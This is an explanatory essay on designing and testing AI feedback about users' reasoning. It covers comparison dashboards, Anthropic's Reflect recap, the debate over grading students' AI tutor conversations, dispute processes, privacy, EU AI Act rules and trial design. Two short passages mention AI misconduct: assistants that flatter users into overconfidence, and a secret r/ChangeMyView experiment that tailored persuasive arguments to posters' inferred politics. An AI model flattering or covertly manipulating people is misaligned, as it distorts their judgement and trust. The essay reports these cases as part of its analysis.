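People usually need something to compare their own data with. Comparisons with other people are the easiest to supply, and they can make students more active. In a 2019 study by Aljohani and colleagues, described by Kaliisa and colleagues, students saw their activity on the course website beside the class average and the activity of the most engaged students. They visited the site and its discussion board considerably more than a comparison group did (0.82 and 0.92), though the researchers had not assigned the groups at random.

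Hellings and Haelermans ran a stricter test, with random assignment and 556 students. Their dashboard showed students on a programming course how they were doing, how the average student was doing and how likely they were to succeed. Marks for exercises rose by 0.48, but the overall course grade rose by only 0.11. The students may have worked harder on the exercises without learning much that helped them elsewhere.

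Comparison can also change how people feel about themselves. Harvey and colleagues showed 238 students graphs of their engagement relative to their classmates'. Self-esteem differed by up to 0.41 depending on whether the comparison was favourable, presumably because students who saw that they were behind felt worse. Roughly half of any group will be below its midpoint, and almost everyone will be behind its most engaged members. In Butler's experiment, low achievers who received grades also did worse by the last session. A reasoning summary that ranked users would probably discourage the people who find reasoning hard.

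Comparing someone with her own past avoids this. Of the dashboard studies, a 2017 study by Jonathan and colleagues is the closest to reasoning, because it measured critical reading. Students could see how often they had commented on texts, how long their comments were, what kinds they had made and whom they had discussed the texts with. They could compare this data only with their own. Their engagement with the reading rose by 0.56 and their critical reading ability by 0.32. The study had 101 students, and the review lists it as randomised in one table and as single-group in another. If there was only one group, ordinary progress over the course could explain the gains.

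A goal that the user chooses seems the best reference point for reasoning, although the case for it is mostly theoretical. Kaliisa and colleagues describe no study that compares chosen goals with the other two reference points. Choosing a goal gives users the sense of choice that matters in cognitive evaluation theory, and lets them decide how much thought a question deserves. The resident might aim to answer the strongest objection before she sends anything to the council. She can tell from her letter whether she has done so, and the goal ends when the council votes. If she instead chose a numeric goal, such as "Raise my objection rate to 70%", it would bring back all the problems of a score.

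### Why a trend line for reasoning misleads

A comparison with one's own past only makes sense if the past tasks were similar. Students on one course work through the same material, while someone who uses an assistant may argue about bus times in April and the main street in May. Objections to a new bus timetable are fairly easy to answer. The closure is harder, because the relevant evidence comes from other towns. Suppose the assistant records how often the resident answers the main objection:

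| | Bus times | Main street | All arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 7 of 10 (70%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| May | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

She did slightly better on both topics in May, yet her overall rate fell by 14 percentage points because she had taken on a harder question. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A chart of her overall rate would make her reasoning look as if it were getting worse, and she could raise the rate again just by going back to bus times.

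The designer could draw a separate line for each topic, but then some of the points would be based on only four arguments. Even with more arguments, chance alone can move the line. If a user makes ten arguments a month and answers the main objection 60% of the time on average, her results in two successive months will differ by at least 20 points about half the time, even if her thinking hasn't changed. The model doing the rating may also change in the meantime, and Sunkavalli found that a new version can shift scores by more than most users could improve.

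The detector's mistakes also build up over a month. If a careful user has 50 conversations and never ignores a strong objection, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of such conversations will flag about five of hers. An assistant that reports a pattern after three flags will then report a false one in about 89% of months, compared with about 8% for the stricter detector, which wrongly flags 2%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, but a detector that misreads one of her favourite phrases will repeat the mistake every time she uses it, and the repetition will look like strong evidence.

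So the number of flags is a poor basis for calling something a pattern. It is safer for the assistant to show her the passages and let her judge whether they have anything in common. If it can't find at least two or three clear examples in comparable situations, it should leave the pattern out, and it will often have nothing to report for the month.

### Claude's Reflect page

Anthropic launched Reflect on 9 July 2026 as a beta for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, a help page from the beta, the recap opens with a paragraph on the month's work, written to name actual themes instead of offering generic praise. It then gives the user's most active day, busiest hour and total number of conversations. It also includes a chart of activity by day and a percentage breakdown of topics.

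The recap has no score for how well she works. It covers four skills, taken from the same framework as the AI Fluency Index, in words. Anthropic defines them as follows:

- Delegation: setting goals and deciding whether and how to use AI for them
- Description: explaining those goals well enough to get useful results
- Discernment: judging accurately how useful the results are
- Diligence: taking responsibility for what one does with AI

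Each observation on the page comes with a next step, which addresses the complaint that feedback raises awareness without leading to action. The user can look back over one, three, six or twelve months. She can also set her own reference points, in the form of quiet hours and dismissible reminders to take a break. Only discernment comes close to reasoning quality, and it covers only how she judges Claude's answers.

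The help page says that the proportions and the written summary may occasionally be inaccurate, and asks users to report errors by clicking a thumb icon. In July, the recap left out incognito chats, any conversation that used a health integration, and work in Claude Cowork and Claude Code, two products for longer tasks. Distressing topics never led the recap or appeared with counts. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean that the recap's patterns reflect only part of what a person does with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges even high-level summaries can reveal sensitive patterns.

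Reflect apparently left beta on 24 November. Jalloh (2026) reports this date in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, having checked the companies' support pages five days later. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the July launch and no change in Reflect's status up to 12 November, which is consistent with that date but doesn't confirm it. Jalloh also found that the Reflect page had moved to Wellbeing in the settings, with a button for deleting stored reflections. It still appeared only for users who had Claude's memory turned on.

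### Whose interests the next step serves

Reflect often suggests using more of Claude's features. Anthropic gives the example of starting a Project, a workspace that saves the user from repeatedly explaining the same background. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* gives another example. Its reporter had been using Claude to find statements by executives for a story on the costs of running AI models, and Reflect suggested creating a fact-checking "skill", a set of saved instructions for Claude. The resulting template had Claude list its source for each claim, its confidence and any caveats. The reporter found it helpful and wouldn't have thought to ask for it.

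The template probably made the reporter's checking easier, since a person can open a listed source. But it also gave Claude part of a job the reporter might otherwise have practised, and it is useful only inside Claude. Begeek's *Reflect, le pari d’Anthropic pour faire de Claude un outil incontournable* (2026) describes the whole page as practical on the surface and very strategic underneath, a way to make Claude a larger part of people's daily lives. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the aim was to help people reach their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of Claude".

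A user with good saved templates may finish her work sooner and also find it harder to switch to a rival. A designer can check whether a suggestion depends on continued use of the app by asking if it would still make sense to someone about to close it. "Read the survey's method section before you quote it" would still make sense, but "Create a survey-checking skill" would not, although it may be good advice for someone who handles surveys every week. A summary should include some suggestions that pass this test, and it would be worth counting, inside the company, how many fail it.

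### The scorecard

Anthropic has also worked on an AI Fluency scorecard, which is closer to a personal score. Shabanov reports in *Anthropic develops AI Fluency scorecard for Claude* that references to it had appeared in Claude's settings. The planned system would go through a user's activity, score each session against a set of behaviours and produce a report. In *Getting Feedback from Claude*, Renee Hobbs, who teaches courses on media literacy and propaganda, describes receiving a scorecard from Claude that covered 11 indicators and drew on her 20 most recent interactions.

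| | Reflect, at its launch | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | Chats from the past month, or up to a year | 20 recent interactions, in Hobbs's account |
| Cowork and Claude Code | Left out | Included, in the plan Shabanov describes |
| How it treats skills | Remarks on four skills, each with a next step | 11 behaviours |
| Numbers | Conversations, busiest day and hour, topic percentages | A score for each session, in the plan Shabanov describes |

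Hobbs mentions the same four skills, so the two clearly share a framework, but they seem to be separate features. Neither Shabanov nor Hobbs connects the scorecard with Reflect, and Anthropic's help page for the recap doesn't mention a scorecard. Hobbs may not have used the feature Shabanov reported on. An earlier report described a prompt that asks Claude for a scorecard, so hers could have come from an ordinary conversation.

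Hobbs lists seven things she already does well, such as checking facts and pushing back when Claude's logic seems off, and three that she isn't yet using regularly "but should be": asking Claude which approach to take before a large project, giving it examples of good work and telling it what role to adopt. All three can be useful, but whether she should do them depends on the task. For her, a list of behaviours has already become a list of things to do more often, even though she reports no total and studies how media influence people. She also found much of the feedback useful and planned to try the ideas with her students.

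Twenty interactions is a small sample for judging habits that most conversations don't call for. The classifiers behind the AI Fluency Index found fact-checking in 8.7% of conversations. Among users who check facts at exactly that rate, about 16% would show no fact-checking in a sample of 20 and would be wrongly told that they don't do it. A longer period, like the one in Reflect's monthly view, would make this error less likely, but it would also mix more topics together.

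### A monthly summary for the main-street user

By the end of June, the resident has written to the council three times, about the main street, the bus timetable and the library's opening hours. She has asked for a summary of how she argued. It might read:

> "In two of your three letters, the first draft left out evidence against your view: the shopkeepers' survey (4 June) and the passenger counts (19 June). Both times you had a reason, and including it made the final letter clearer. In the library letter, you dealt with the visitor figures without a prompt. Was anything different about that one? You could try writing down the best evidence against your view before you start a draft. You can do this on paper."

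The dates link to the passages, so she can check each claim in a minute. The summary includes the library letter because listing only her lapses would be misleading, and because the exception may be more useful to her than the lapses. She may have known the library better or cared less about the outcome. The assistant can't tell, so it asks. She can follow the suggestion in a few minutes without the assistant.

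July's summary won't add to the count in "two of your three" or include a comparison with it, because the July letters will be about other things. If she has chosen a goal, such as answering the strongest objection before she sends a letter, the summary can show her the relevant passage from each letter and let her decide whether she met it.

The summary doesn't mention that she lowered her forecast, which is already in her notes. It doesn't compare her letters with other people's or call her open-minded or defensive. It also leaves out the hours she spent and how many times she disagreed with the assistant. Some of these figures might interest her, and she can ask for them, but none would help her with the next letter.

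She should be able to mark any sentence as wrong, and the assistant should then drop it instead of defending it. If she explains that the passenger counts arrived only after her first draft, only one example of the pattern remains, so later summaries should leave the pattern out too. Old patterns should expire even if she doesn't dispute them. A remark that was fair in June can become a fixed judgment of her by December if the assistant keeps reading her new letters with it in mind, so each month's summary should start from that month's letters alone. If she writes nothing to the council in August, she should get no summary for that month.

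## Deciding who sees the feedback and what depends on it

If a teacher or employer also reads the assistant's comments, the resident has more reason to write for that reader, and a mistake by the assistant can do her real harm. So feedback on reasoning should be private by default, and users should be free to share parts of it. AI ratings of reasoning are too unreliable to decide a mark or a job. There is a serious case for grading students' conversations with AI, because many students barely use an AI tutor when nothing depends on it, but the evidence so far doesn't show that grades make them think harder.

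### Four arrangements

Suppose the resident's letter is also an assignment for an evening course in local government. The assistant's comments on her draft could go to her alone, or further:

| Who sees the feedback | Gain | Pressure to perform | Harm from a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | She can be honest about doubts and weak arguments | Low, though she may want to look good to herself | She wastes a minute, or doubts a sound argument |
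| People she chooses | Someone who knows the subject can help | Low at first, higher once most people share | Small, if she checks the comment before sending it |
| Her teacher or employer | They can spot a difficulty that the finished work hides | High, because she knows they are reading | It can lower their opinion of her without her knowing |
| Whoever decides a grade or job | She has a strong reason to make an effort | Highest | She can lose marks or work |

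If only the user sees the feedback, she can try out a bad argument or admit that her confidence has dropped from 80% to 65%, but she can also ignore everything the assistant tells her. Anthropic did not offer Reflect on its team and enterprise plans at launch, which keeps the page out of accounts that employers run, although a manager could still ask for a screenshot.

Some people are happy to share assessments of themselves. Bull's *Open Learner Models for Language Learning* describes a set of 31 learner models (a tutoring system's estimates of what a student knows), 25 of which students had opened to all their instructors. But voluntary sharing can become practically compulsory. Suppose an employer invites applicants to attach a reasoning score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If everyone above 50 attaches theirs, the employer will assume that the rest average 25. Anyone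 between 25 and 50 then does better by attaching a score too, which lowers the average of those who haven't, until almost everyone has to share. Comments on a single letter are less likely to create this pressure, because an employer can't easily rank applicants by them.

A teacher who sees the feedback may notice that a student keeps misreading survey results, and explain the problem in five minutes. However, a student who knows that the teacher is reading can do her rough thinking in another chatbot and paste a neater version into the one the teacher sees, so the teacher learns less about how she thinks. Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability suggests that teachers can reduce the pressure to please by not revealing their own view of the issue. This is harder at work, where employees often know what the boss wants to hear.

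In the effort model, making a grade depend on the feedback increases the weight on the score, so students gain more from display. The detector's mistakes also matter more. Suppose 30 students each submit ten conversations, and no student ignores a strong objection in any of them. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of these conversations would produce 30 false accusations, and the stricter version, at 2%, would produce six. The stricter detector also misses more real faults, so two students who make the same mistake can get different marks.

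### What students did with an optional tutor

The case for attaching stakes to feedback starts with evidence that students make little use of AI tutors without them. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, during their existing remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

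The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the platform's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger estimate of 0.14 for the effect of a full year of active participation.

In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match messages to exercises for 563 students. Of these, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only 33% of the days they practised. Even when they made a mistake in an exercise, the median student messaged the tutor only 17% of the time.

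Most messages in this trial were related to the exercise, but few showed any thinking. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 12.6% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Kentz, a teacher whose argument for grading builds on the trial, writes that the conversations were rarely about maths, but only 9.3% of messages were off-task, such as requests for jokes.

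In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open by default soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. Use was also low in an AI tutoring programme studied by Stanford. LA School Report says students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the plan was two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

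### The case for grading the conversation

Kentz (2026), in *Want Students to Think With AI?*, argues that schools which want AI to support thinking can't make its use optional. He says students with a choice pick the chatbot in the next tab that gives them the answer. Students who are required to use a tutor will take part, but they can still put in no effort. He proposes making the conversation itself the assessment, so that students know what they have to show and that someone will judge it.

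The conversation is worth looking at because, unlike a finished essay, a transcript can show a student asking for evidence, rejecting a suggestion or changing her plan. Students also learn from grades what a school takes seriously. If every other assignment counts, they will often give an ungraded exercise in careful reasoning the lowest priority.

Kentz tried the idea with Aimée Skidmore and 21 final-year students at an international school in Switzerland. Over four weeks, the students compared transcripts of strong and weak conversations and built a rubric with their teacher. They then used ChatGPT to brainstorm for a media project and handed in their full transcripts. Their grades depended on how precisely they asked questions, how critically they responded to suggestions, and whether they kept ownership of the thinking.

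Afterwards, 18 of the 21 students said they had changed their approach to AI. The number who felt completely confident of getting good responses rose from two to 11. Kentz recognises that rising confidence can be a bad sign, and reports that two students became much more confident but also dismissive. Four others became less sure that they could judge the AI's accuracy, which he regards as healthy. The pilot had no control group, most of its data was self-reported, and he treats it as a starting point.

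Grading chats takes time. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Kentz limits conversations to around ten messages, but a class of 30 still produces about 300 messages to read. He also asks students to reflect before and after the chat. In one exercise, they explain a concept such as tangent lines to an AI playing a confused classmate. He compares the present to the early days of composition studies, when teachers hadn't yet agreed on how to evaluate an essay.

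A limit of ten messages makes marking manageable, but it may encourage students to plan their ten best messages elsewhere. A student could ask a second chatbot for three sharp questions and a polite disagreement, then paste them in. Pasting in messages would be less useful to her if she also had to explain one of her choices aloud, without the AI.

### Whether low use means that grades would help

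Low voluntary use shows that access alone is not enough. The Khanmigo trial can't show how grades would have affected use, because no group received grades for its conversations.

A student who is silent in the chat may still be thinking. Someone who gets an exercise wrong may see the mistake at once, or ask the teacher. Oreopoulos and Low point out that even bare answers are ambiguous, because a tutor that asks questions invites short replies. Among the students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week had higher scores, but those who chatted more did no better once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect that more messages would have led to more learning.

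A companion experiment comes closer to testing what a requirement does. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise maths with or without an AI tutor. They also randomly required some to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In the first exercise, this rule led students to complete 4.62 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. The rule by itself produced no clear gain on a test a week later.

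Combining the rule with the tutor looked more promising. Among students under the rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the material from the first exercise than those without it, although the difference was only marginally significant. A requirement may therefore help when it gives students a reason to use good support. But students had to answer new questions correctly to satisfy the rule, and correct answers are much harder to fake than the signs of critical thinking required by a rubric for conversations. The experiment also covered only one practice session, whereas a grade could influence students for a whole term.

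Students in Kentz's pilot might have learned as much without a grade, because they also compared good and bad transcripts and discussed what made the difference. Kentz also recalls seeing "the beginnings of meaningful engagement" when he required students to use AI tools, monitored their conversations and gave them feedback. This is some support for having a teacher read the chats, but it doesn't show that grading them helps. Another option is closer supervision, which Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied in 83 residential government schools in India that used Khan Academy, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*.

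Grading would probably get students to write more and fuller messages. If a school tries it, the teacher should do the marking, and the conversation should count for only a small part of the grade, so that students have less to gain by performing or lose through a mistake. The case for grading is weaker for adults who use an assistant by choice, since they have no syllabus to complete. A resident who asks for one fact about the survey and closes the app may have done all the thinking her question needed.

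### Letting people inspect and dispute a judgement

Tutoring systems have long kept models of what each student knows. An open learner model lets the student, and sometimes a teacher, see what the system has concluded. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) describes versions in which the student can only view the model, can negotiate its contents with the system, or can edit it directly. It also cites four questions for designers from Susan Bull and Judy Kay, two leading researchers in the field: why open the model, which parts to open, how people can view and change it, and who has access.

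Conati and colleagues describe a negotiable model built by Mabbott and Bull. A student who disagrees with an assessment can propose a change. The system then shows its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If the student still disagrees, she can try to get the assessment changed by answering a few targeted questions.

Some evidence suggests that people learn better with an open model, which lets them see the system's assessment of them. In a study of 28 young people practising for job interviews with AI recruiters, the half who could see the system's assessment of behaviour such as eye contact and fluency improved significantly on key behaviours. Long and Aleven had students using an algebra tutoring system rate their own knowledge before seeing the system's rating, and found that students who used the open model learned significantly better. An assistant could similarly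 ask the resident how well her draft deals with objections before it comments.

More control isn't always better. Mabbott and Bull's students liked a fully editable model least, because they didn't trust their own judgement and expected help from the system. The evidence is anecdotal, and Conati and colleagues cite a later editable model that improved learning when the system gave detailed support. Still, the students' reaction suggests that beginners need to see why the assistant reached its conclusion as well as be able to edit it.

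These studies mostly concern skills that a system can test with another question, whereas a judgement about reasoning usually refers to something in the past. If the assistant claims that the resident left out the passenger counts, asking her about buses now won't settle whether she had the counts at the time. Making her convince the assistant would also put the burden of proof on her, even though the assistant made the claim. When the feedback is private, the assistant should drop any comment she rejects. If others rely on the comment, neither she nor the assistant can decide alone whether it stays, because a teacher can't trust a record that students freely rewrite, and students can't trust one that only the software controls.

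A correction process for shared feedback could work like this:

1. The assistant shows the user each comment, with the passage behind it, before anyone else sees it.
2. The user marks a comment as wrong and, if she wants, explains why.
3. The assistant hides the disputed comment and stops using it in later feedback. No decision relies on it in the meantime.
4. A person with access to the full context reviews the passage and her explanation, ideally before seeing the assistant's verdict.
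5. The reviewer withdraws the comment, corrects it or keeps it with her reply attached, and gives her the reason.
6. If the comment was wrong, the company or school informs everyone who received it and reverses any mark or decision that relied on it.

The company should also count successful disputes, since several about the same kind of comment probably mean the detector is faulty. But a low number of disputes doesn't prove the detector is accurate, because students may not want to challenge a teacher's software, and people who trust the assistant too much may accept a false description of themselves.

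Records can be decisive when the stakes are high. *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, a guide from the trade union Union Syndicale, describes a case in which logs showed that a data input error had triggered a worker's automated dismissal. The worker used the logs to get the dismissal reversed.

### Privacy

A record of how someone argues also reveals what she thinks. The resident's letters show her views on cars and libraries, but the same assistant may have helped her argue about abortion or faith schools. It could infer her politics or religion without asking. In the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, researchers used guesses about posters' politics to tailor arguments to them. EU data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs. Feedback on reasoning doesn't need such inferences, so a designer should rule them out.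 Removing labels such as "conservative" isn't enough if the product keeps quotations that make her politics obvious. A summary for a teacher could omit the topic and state that the user answered the main objection.

Private comments should expire after a few months unless the user saves them, because old feedback becomes less useful to her but stays just as revealing. If feedback has affected a grade or job, she may need it as evidence to challenge the decision. The company or school should keep that feedback until the time for an appeal has passed, and use it for nothing else.

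Even if a company collects practice conversations for a harmless purpose, it could later use them to train models, target advertising or sell a screening service to employers. The resident may have argued for a position she rejects just to test it, and a recruiter would have no way to know. Any new use should require her fresh consent, and she should still get the feedback if she refuses.

Children need stronger protection because they often can't refuse. When a teacher makes a tool compulsory, a 13-year-old's click on "I agree" is weak evidence of consent. Schools should collect less from children, delete it sooner and keep remarks about their reasoning out of records that are passed on from year to year. The European Commission has updated its advice to schools on AI, student data and privacy, but Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* notes that the advice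 isn't binding.

### The EU's rules for systems that evaluate people

The EU AI Act sets extra duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of legal compliance, for systems it classes as high-risk, including some that evaluate students or workers. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, and data protection law already applies.

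Whether feedback on reasoning counts as high-risk depends largely on what people use it for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish assessment that leads to a grade or qualification from feedback that only supports learning. The draft guidelines and the Commission's example pages, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* and the European Commission's *Employment*, cover several cases close to the four arrangements:

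| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A student chooses a tool for informal practice that leads to no recognised credential | No |
| A tutoring system gives students feedback during a course, with no effect on grades | No |
| A learning assistant's reports help a teacher decide grades | Yes |
| An employee alone receives feedback on voluntary training | No |
| A law firm allocates work using a score based on associates' behaviour | Yes |
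| A system scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | Yes |

The learning assistant in the third row may give the same comments as the tutoring system in the second, but it becomes high-risk because a teacher uses its reports for grades. A company that sells feedback for practice should therefore make comments difficult to export to a gradebook.

Employers have less room than teachers to look at feedback without triggering the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines exclude systems that track students' progress and give teachers insights, if those systems only support learning. But Recital 57 of the EU AI Act includes systems for monitoring or evaluating workers, because they can affect careers and livelihoods. A dashboard that showed managers how well their staff reason would probably be high-risk even if no promotion formally depended on it.

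The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban may not cover remarks based only on typed text, because the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data such as faces and voices. Even so, an assistant has no good reason to tell a teacher that a student seemed defensive.

In Kentz's pilot, students handed in their transcripts to be assessed against a rubric they had helped write. If a teacher marks such transcripts, the chatbot isn't evaluating anyone, so the rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply. Those rules will apply from December 2027 if a school has an AI system propose the grades.

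## Testing whether the feedback improves thinking

To find out whether its feedback improves reasoning, a company has to compare people who receive it with similar people who don't. The comparison should use new topics and continue after the feedback stops. Users' opinions, time in the app and on-screen scores don't show whether reasoning has improved, because all three can improve while people's thinking stays the same.

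Results from similar products are a poor substitute for a trial, as two large university trials of AI teaching tools found opposite effects. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in classes where instructors had designed their own AI tools, relative to other classes. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates, some of whom had an AI tutor built into their courses. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

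### A trial in four stages

Suppose the company that makes the resident's assistant recruits volunteers who already use it to think about local questions. Everyone first writes a short argument on a set topic without help, as a baseline. The company then randomly divides them into three groups for eight weeks. One group gets no feedback on its reasoning, another gets descriptive comments, and the third gets a score out of 100. The software also scores the first two groups but doesn't show them the results, so the company can tell how much seeing the scores raises them.

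All three groups should use the same assistant. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, the control group's chatbot had the same interface, language model and modes as the chatbot being tested, so having a chatbot could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

| Stage | What people do | What a difference from the no-feedback group could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–8, feedback on | Use the assistant as usual | A change in everyday work |
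| Week 9, held-out test | Argue about a familiar kind of topic and an unfamiliar one, without the assistant | Learning on the first, transfer on the second |
| Weeks 10–13, feedback off | Use the assistant as usual, then take another held-out test | Dependence, if a lead disappears or turns into a deficit |
| Week 14, free choice | Receive three more questions, with evidence, that nobody will rate | Lost motivation, if they examine less of the evidence |

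A held-out measure tests for the same quality the feedback addresses, but users never see their results and gain nothing from doing well. Users might read six short documents on an unfamiliar topic, such as whether a hospital should move a clinic out of town, with strong evidence on each side. Half the users would get this topic in the first test and half in the second, so that a difference in difficulty between topics isn't mistaken for progress.

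Two people would rate each argument without knowing which group its writer was in. They would assess how the writer dealt with the strongest evidence against her view and whether her confidence fitted the evidence. Habits picked up from the feedback could reveal the writer's group, so the company should also ask the raters to guess it. If they guess much better than chance, the ratings aren't really blind.

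People take the held-out tests without the assistant because its contribution would otherwise be hard to separate from theirs. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study a technical topic and write an essay, with or without AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. The AI group led by 0.34 standard deviations on the first essay and 0.24 on the second. Students who had mainly let AI write for them no longer had a lead on the second essay, but the paper's percentages imply there were only about seven of them. Because both essays were on the same topic, the second measured what students remembered, not whether they could reason better about something new.

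The period without feedback helps distinguish learning from dependence. If the comments group stays ahead, they have probably learned something. If they fall back to the level of the no-feedback group, the comments worked as reminders, which may still be useful but shouldn't be described as training. If they fall below that level, they may have stopped checking their own arguments. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, found a similar pattern with direct help from AI. Consultants with ChatGPT did better on data science tasks outside their skills, but the researchers found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions without it afterwards. Maier and colleagues gave their unaided test straight after practice, so it couldn't show whether the benefit of comments lasted.

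The free choice should be whether to keep reasoning. If the company only offered to turn the feedback back on, it would learn whether people liked the feature or felt they needed it. Etkin's readers read less after their page count was removed, and people could similarly examine less evidence after losing a score.

### Keeping the groups comparable

Random assignment helps little if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In their first fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. People with an AI assistant could get those answers from it, so the rules removed only 6 of 191 people from the AI group but 43 of 163 from the control group. The AI group got 57% of the final problems right and the control group 74%, but the remaining control group was probably more able, which exaggerated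 the harm from AI. In the next experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before using AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A company testing feedback should include everyone it assigned to a group in its analysis, even those who turned the feedback off.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Vantage, in which students work with AI teammates and are scored on skills such as evaluating ideas. Students saw their scores on six practice tasks but not on the tests given before and after the course. The researchers had hoped to compare the two tests, but only 37 students completed both, and only 24 of those had usable scores.

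The study instead used business plans that teachers or volunteer judges marked with the course's own rubrics. The 36 students assigned to Vantage averaged 67.6%, compared with 60.5% for 16 who did similar tasks on worksheets. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Students who did five or six Vantage tasks averaged 79.7% and those who did none averaged 59.3%, but keener students probably did more tasks.

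If a company doesn't want to deny anyone the feature, it can randomise when people get it. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026), each of 759 business students used an AI tool before two randomly chosen case discussions out of ten, so students with the tool on a given day could be compared with those without it. This design suits short-lived effects. If feedback teaches a lasting skill, people who had it early will keep the skill in the later period, and the comparison will understate the effect.

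### Why satisfaction, time and the displayed score can't decide it

In Li and colleagues' trial, about 16 students with the AI tools said the tools had improved the course for every one who said they had made it worse. Yet their course evaluations did not differ significantly from those in classes without the tools (−0.11 standard deviations). A company that surveyed only its users would have missed this comparison. Students with the tools learned more, but their evaluations didn't reflect it. Satisfaction can also mislead in the opposite direction, since people like sycophantic assistants but become overconfident when using them.

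Time in the app is just as ambiguous. The resident might spend an extra hour reading the survey or adding padding to raise her score. Less time could mean that she has given up or that she now spots a weak argument sooner. In the trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, recorded activity and grades both fell, but Li and colleagues found that learning rose with no detectable change in engagement.

The displayed score is the worst of the three measures for judging the feature, because people in one group can see it and try to raise it. It is still worth recording because a gap between it and the held-out measure is the clearest sign of gaming.

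### How many people the trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when there is a real one. *How big a sample do I need?* gives the example of a researcher who tests a language programme with ten families per group and finds nothing (p = 0.23), most likely because the effect is small and she needed far more families. For two equal groups, a good approximation is:

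People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from setting power at 80%. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 393 people per group. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* gives the same figure. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

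A three-group trial designed to detect an effect of 0.2 needs 1,179 people in total to finish. If a quarter drop out, it has to start with 1,572. If only half of a group reads the comments, an effect of 0.2 on readers averages 0.1 across the group, and the trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. The company should name its main comparison in advance, because testing three groups on several outcomes makes at least one good result more likely to appear by chance.

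A difference of 0.1 may be worth detecting, since Li and colleagues cite 0.10 as the median improvement in a set of randomised trials in schools. A trial with 50 people per group would almost certainly miss an effect of that size.

### Reading a result that looks like gaming

Suppose 393 people finish in each group. Compared with the no-feedback group, the score group's displayed scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations and its held-out test results by 0.05. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true gains probably fall in ranges that don't overlap: 0.36 to 0.64 for displayed scores and −0.09 to 0.19 for the held-out test.

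Better reasoning should raise both measures. If each tracks reasoning imperfectly, the expected rise is:

Rise in a measure = its correlation with reasoning quality × rise in reasoning quality

Suppose that, before anyone tried to raise their scores, reasoning quality had a correlation of 0.5 with the displayed score and 0.7 with the held-out test. If better reasoning alone had raised displayed scores by 0.5 standard deviations, reasoning would have improved by a full standard deviation and held-out results would have risen by 0.7. They rose by 0.05, which suggests that reasoning improved by about 0.07. That improvement explains less than 0.04 of the 0.5 rise in displayed scores. Most of the rest probably came from changes that earn points without improving an argument.

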